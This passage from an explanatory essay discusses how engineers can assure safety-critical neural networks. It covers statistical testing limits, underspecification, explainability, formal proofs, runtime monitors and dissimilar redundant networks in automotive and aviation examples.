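Telling 1 in 100,000 from 2 in 100,000 takes about 2.35 million cases per network.

Testing both networks on the same images can reduce these numbers. In the best case, the worse network misses every pedestrian the better one misses, plus some others, and about 8,000 shared cases would be enough for the first comparison. If the two networks' misses are unrelated, sharing the images barely reduces the numbers. Thirty frames of one pedestrian count as roughly one case whether or not the networks share images. The result also applies only to these two trained networks, not to their architectures.

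Showing that one network meets a limit can take fewer cases. If a network misses a share p of pedestrians, its chance of detecting all n independent pedestrians is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After n cases without a miss, designers can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 3/n.

| Claim | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|
| One network misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000, with no misses |
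| One network misses fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 300,000, with no misses |
| A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is better than 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 for each network |
| A miss rate of 1 in 100,000 is better than 2 in 100,000 | 2.35 million for each network |

The results in the first two rows are harder to achieve than they look. A network that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 cases has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a miss. To have an 80% chance, a network needs a miss rate about 13 times lower than the limit.

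A common requirement for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets it would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed to fail on one in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they tested a single unit, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 units at once.

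Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could fix faults as they find them and predict the reliability of the final version. Extrapolating from an experiment in which researchers had debugged six programs, they estimated that testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last fault they had to remove from one of them. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure is only 1.32 years. A pedestrian detector handles many images per second, so this doesn't help its designers.

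Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a perfect test record can justify. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, the chance that a system will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and only about a 0.1% chance of another million. Justifying higher confidence requires a reason from outside the test.

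One such reason might be that the developers' method has always worked before. But if we know only that it succeeded in all n previous projects, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90% after eight successes. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a long test raises confidence, but not dramatically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, yet recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

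Regulators could hardly solve the problem by relaxing the requirement. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one in 30 years. But a network rarely has to meet the requirement alone. If other parts of the system catch most of its errors, a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours may be enough for the network. Showing that it meets this limit would take 300,000 hours of testing, which a hundred units could complete in about four months. The designers would then also need evidence that the other parts catch most of the errors.

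### Networks that score alike and behave differently

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google described a problem they called underspecification. Many different networks can fit the same training data and get the same test score, and which one a training run produces depends on chance. They trained copies of a classifier for photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed. The copies did almost equally well on ordinary test images, but their results varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Le and Cao's digit recognisers are a more recent and more extreme example. Their accuracy was nearly identical, but their certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

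A small change in the training data can have a similar effect. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) built a network that predicts whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. They trained one version on data that included patients whom doctors had to put back on the ventilator within 48 hours, and another without those patients. Accuracy changed only slightly. For one patient, however, the version trained without them correctly predicted that ventilation should continue, while the other predicted that the patient was ready. This case shows that similar accuracy can hide a mistake that matters, because removing a breathing tube too early may force doctors to reinsert it urgently. It doesn't show how common such disagreements are, since Jia and colleagues picked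 this patient because the two versions disagreed.

Such networks could look equivalent in an ablation with one overall endpoint. Designers can reduce this risk by also comparing the variants in stress tests, for example with fog, a dirty lens or a new camera, but these tests cover only conditions that somebody has thought of.

The choice of components has the same limitation. Suppose most pedestrians in the training images are on zebra crossings, so the detector learns to rely partly on the stripes. The detector has no separate stripe branch that the designers could remove. If they retrain it without the depth branch, the new network will probably rely on the stripes too, and comparing the two networks won't reveal a flaw they share. The designers could expose the flaw by painting out the stripes in the test images, but they would first have to suspect that the detector relies on them.

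An ablation result can also become outdated before the network is deployed. Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén, in *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, point out that an aircraft rarely uses the same hardware as the training laboratory. Its processors draw less power and may calculate less accurately, and engineers typically prune and quantise the network to make it fit. Forsberg and colleagues say that engineers must guarantee that the trained network's properties survive the transfer, but the paper doesn't measure whether those properties survive.

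Suppose quantisation raises the full detector's misses from 40 pedestrians to 45 and the camera-only network's from 46 to 47, perhaps because the layer that merges the branches is sensitive to rounding. The depth branch then prevents two misses instead of six. The designers can allow for this by pruning and quantising both networks in the same way before comparing them. Retraining on new data is harder to allow for, since the designers may have to repeat the ablation. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* also warns that retraining raises new certification questions even when it improves performance.

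### Does anyone have to understand the network?

People who work on certification disagree about whether good test results are enough. Military & Aerospace Electronics argues that they aren't, and that engineers must also know where a model's confidence decreases and be able to find out why it reached a particular conclusion. For example, engineers have some reason to trust a detector on a street they never tested if they know it finds people by their shape, but they have a reason not to trust it if it finds them by the stripes on the road.

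The draft of the joint aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is based on performance. In their presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE state that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Engineers set requirements for performance, data quality and the development process, and a deployed model must meet them to qualify. An advantage is that reviewers can check the same number, whereas they may disagree about whether an explanation is convincing. The draft also restricts the assurance level and learning in service, partly to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

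Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Forsberg and colleagues say that a safety-critical network's decisions must be explainable, but they accept statistics from validation data as an explanation for an object detector. These statistics should show that the detector gives the right class a much higher probability than the others and that its boxes closely match the real objects. A supporter of measured performance could accept this standard, but an accident investigator would learn very little from the statistics about why the network overlooked a particular runway light.

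The ventilator study by Jia and colleagues tested what explanations can add. They would prefer a model that people can read directly if it performed about as well as an opaque one, but in their data it didn't. The neural network had an AUROC of 0.923 for distinguishing patients who still needed the ventilator from those ready to come off it. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and is much easier to read, scored 0.827. They therefore chose the network and applied explanation methods to it after training.

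One method ranked the network's inputs by influence. The patient's level of sedation came first, followed by oxygen concentration and ventilator mode, while ethnicity, gender and age had almost no influence. This ranking fits medical knowledge, and doctors could not have learned it from the score of 0.923. Another method looked for small input changes that would reverse a prediction. For one patient, at least five of the 25 inputs had to change, so the prediction didn't depend on a single reading. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient is not enough to show that the network is robust.

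They conclude that good performance is necessary but not sufficient, and that explanations are valuable evidence but can't assure safety by themselves. An explanation added after training only approximates the network. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary. A ranking averaged over all patients can also look sensible even if, for a few of them, the network relies on something irrelevant.

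Relying on measured performance is easiest to justify when tests can densely cover a narrow domain and the system can tolerate some errors. As the gaps between tests grow, explanations matter more but become harder for engineers to check. An ablation is useful both to people who accept measured performance and to those who want explanations, because it measures a component's effect and can test the designers' reason for including it. However, it can't explain an individual decision by the network.

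Jia and colleagues' comparison of two training sets was a kind of ablation that removed data. They calculated which training examples had made the prediction for the disputed patient worse. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients who had gone back on the ventilator, and the researchers decided to leave that group out. The prediction for one patient is weak evidence for excluding a whole group. Retraining with and without the group, using several seeds and scoring the results on every kind of patient, would have given better evidence.

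### Tests, proofs and monitors

Requirements-based tests supply the absolute evidence that an ablation lacks. If the detector must find pedestrians at 40 metres, at night and in rain, engineers collect cases for each combination and set a limit for each. They also have to show that no condition is missing. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that reads airport signs. Engineers tagged every image with the airport, weather, time of day and distance that the written requirements called for, so reviewers could see which requirements had too few images. Designers can also use such tags to split an ablation's results by condition with almost no extra work.

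Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a region, not just for a sample. For example, it could prove that no small change in brightness makes the detector miss a particular pedestrian. According to Christensen and colleagues, a tool called Reluplex proved ten properties of early networks for aircraft collision avoidance, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. A later comparison of several tools found none that could both handle large networks and always determine whether a property holds.

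A proof also covers only what engineers can express in mathematics, and nobody can write a formula for every possible image of a pedestrian. Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Ablation can help designers find a structure that is easier to verify. In their comparison of monotone networks, Alavi and colleagues measured whether training produced a safety certificate within 12 hours.

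Runtime monitoring deals with errors that remain after testing. A simpler component checks the network during use and switches to a safe fallback if something looks wrong. In the car, it could compare the detector's output with the raw laser measurements and brake if something solid is ahead. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, examines this approach together with plans for handling failures in flight, and concludes that aviation still needs significant advances in safety frameworks and certification processes. The useful ablation for a monitor is to switch it off in simulation and count the dangerous errors it had been catching and the needless stops it had caused.

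### Two networks that check each other

The runway-sign classifier is meant to warn pilots, or brake automatically, if an aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission. Dmitriev and colleagues aimed for level C and used two dissimilar networks. YOLOv2, which has a 19-layer backbone, finds and classifies signs in a single step. Faster R-CNN, which has a 50-layer backbone, first locates possible signs and then classifies them. Different people developed the networks in different programming languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators.

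A monitor compares the two outputs. It passes on the first network's answer only if both networks name the same sign and their boxes overlap enough, where

overlap = area in both boxes/area in at least one box.

Dmitriev and colleagues set the threshold at 0.32 so that the system would still give an answer more than 95% of the time. This is lenient, since two boxes of equal size pass if they share about half their area.

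The study then went through 23 certification objectives that apply at level C. It met 14 directly and covered 4 by testing the networks rather than the code that would run on the aircraft. It used the redundant architecture as its justification for the remaining 5, which include tracing the detailed design to requirements and measuring structural coverage. Conventional methods can't do either meaningfully for a network. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that with two networks and a monitor, each network needs only level D for the whole system to reach level C.

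The argument is sound only if the two networks rarely make the same mistake at the same time. Dmitriev and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.66 between the boxes, but they do not report how often both networks were wrong together, which can happen even when the networks agree.

Butler and Finelli explain why engineers can't assume that such failures are independent. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in a million, and the system fails when at least two of them do. If their failures are independent, the system fails on about 3 inputs in a trillion. If they aren't, the rate could be thousands of times higher, and tests might not reveal it. Two programs that fail together once in 10 million hours would probably show no joint failure in 100 years of testing. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions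 failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version. Suppose each sign reader gets 0.1% of signs wrong in clear air and 10% in fog, and one sign in ten is in fog. Each network then misreads about 1.1% of signs overall. If the errors were independent, both would misread the same sign about once in 8,400 signs. But in fog, both misread 1% of signs, or about one in 1,000 signs overall. The monitor would still catch cases where the two wrong answers differ. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which such diversity improved reliability, though by much less than independence would imply, so the second network is probably worth having.

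Ablation can test this kind of architecture well. The engineers could remove the second network and the monitor, then count how many more wrong answers reach the pilot and how much more often the system answers. They could also remove one difference between the networks at a time, for instance by retraining both on images from the same simulator, and see whether joint errors increase. They would learn much less about whether the system deserves level C by removing a layer from YOLOv2.

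### A structure that guarantees its output

The Safety Nets in Christensen and colleagues' August 2026 study avoid the sampling problem because the researchers could check every entry in a finite table. The system for turns uses 40 small networks, which left some 7,500 of about 2.15 million entries for the small table to correct. The system for climbs and descents uses 9 networks, which left roughly 810,000 of about 36.5 million entries to correct. On a workstation processor, each system took less than 50 millionths of a second on average to give an answer, and the aircraft needs about one answer per second.

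The small table can't correct a mistake in the original one. Between grid points, the computer rounds the aircraft's situation to the nearest grid point, while the original system blends the values of neighbouring points, so the two systems can give different advice there. An earlier Safety Net for turns was guaranteed across whole regions between the points, but to make the proof feasible, its developers fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only one value of the time until their closest approach.

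Designers can show that the advice is correct on the grid without explaining the networks or running an ablation. If they removed the small table, the first system would give wrong advice for 0.35% of entries and the second for 2.23%. Changing the number of layers would affect only the size of the package.

Christensen and colleagues' comparisons help reduce that size. Training small networks to name only the best advice, instead of reproducing the score of every option, cut the typical share of entries left for the table by at least a factor of ten. The largest remaining reduction may come from a more compact file format for the table rather than from the networks. The researchers estimate that this format would shrink the system for climbs and descents from 223 megabytes to about 20.
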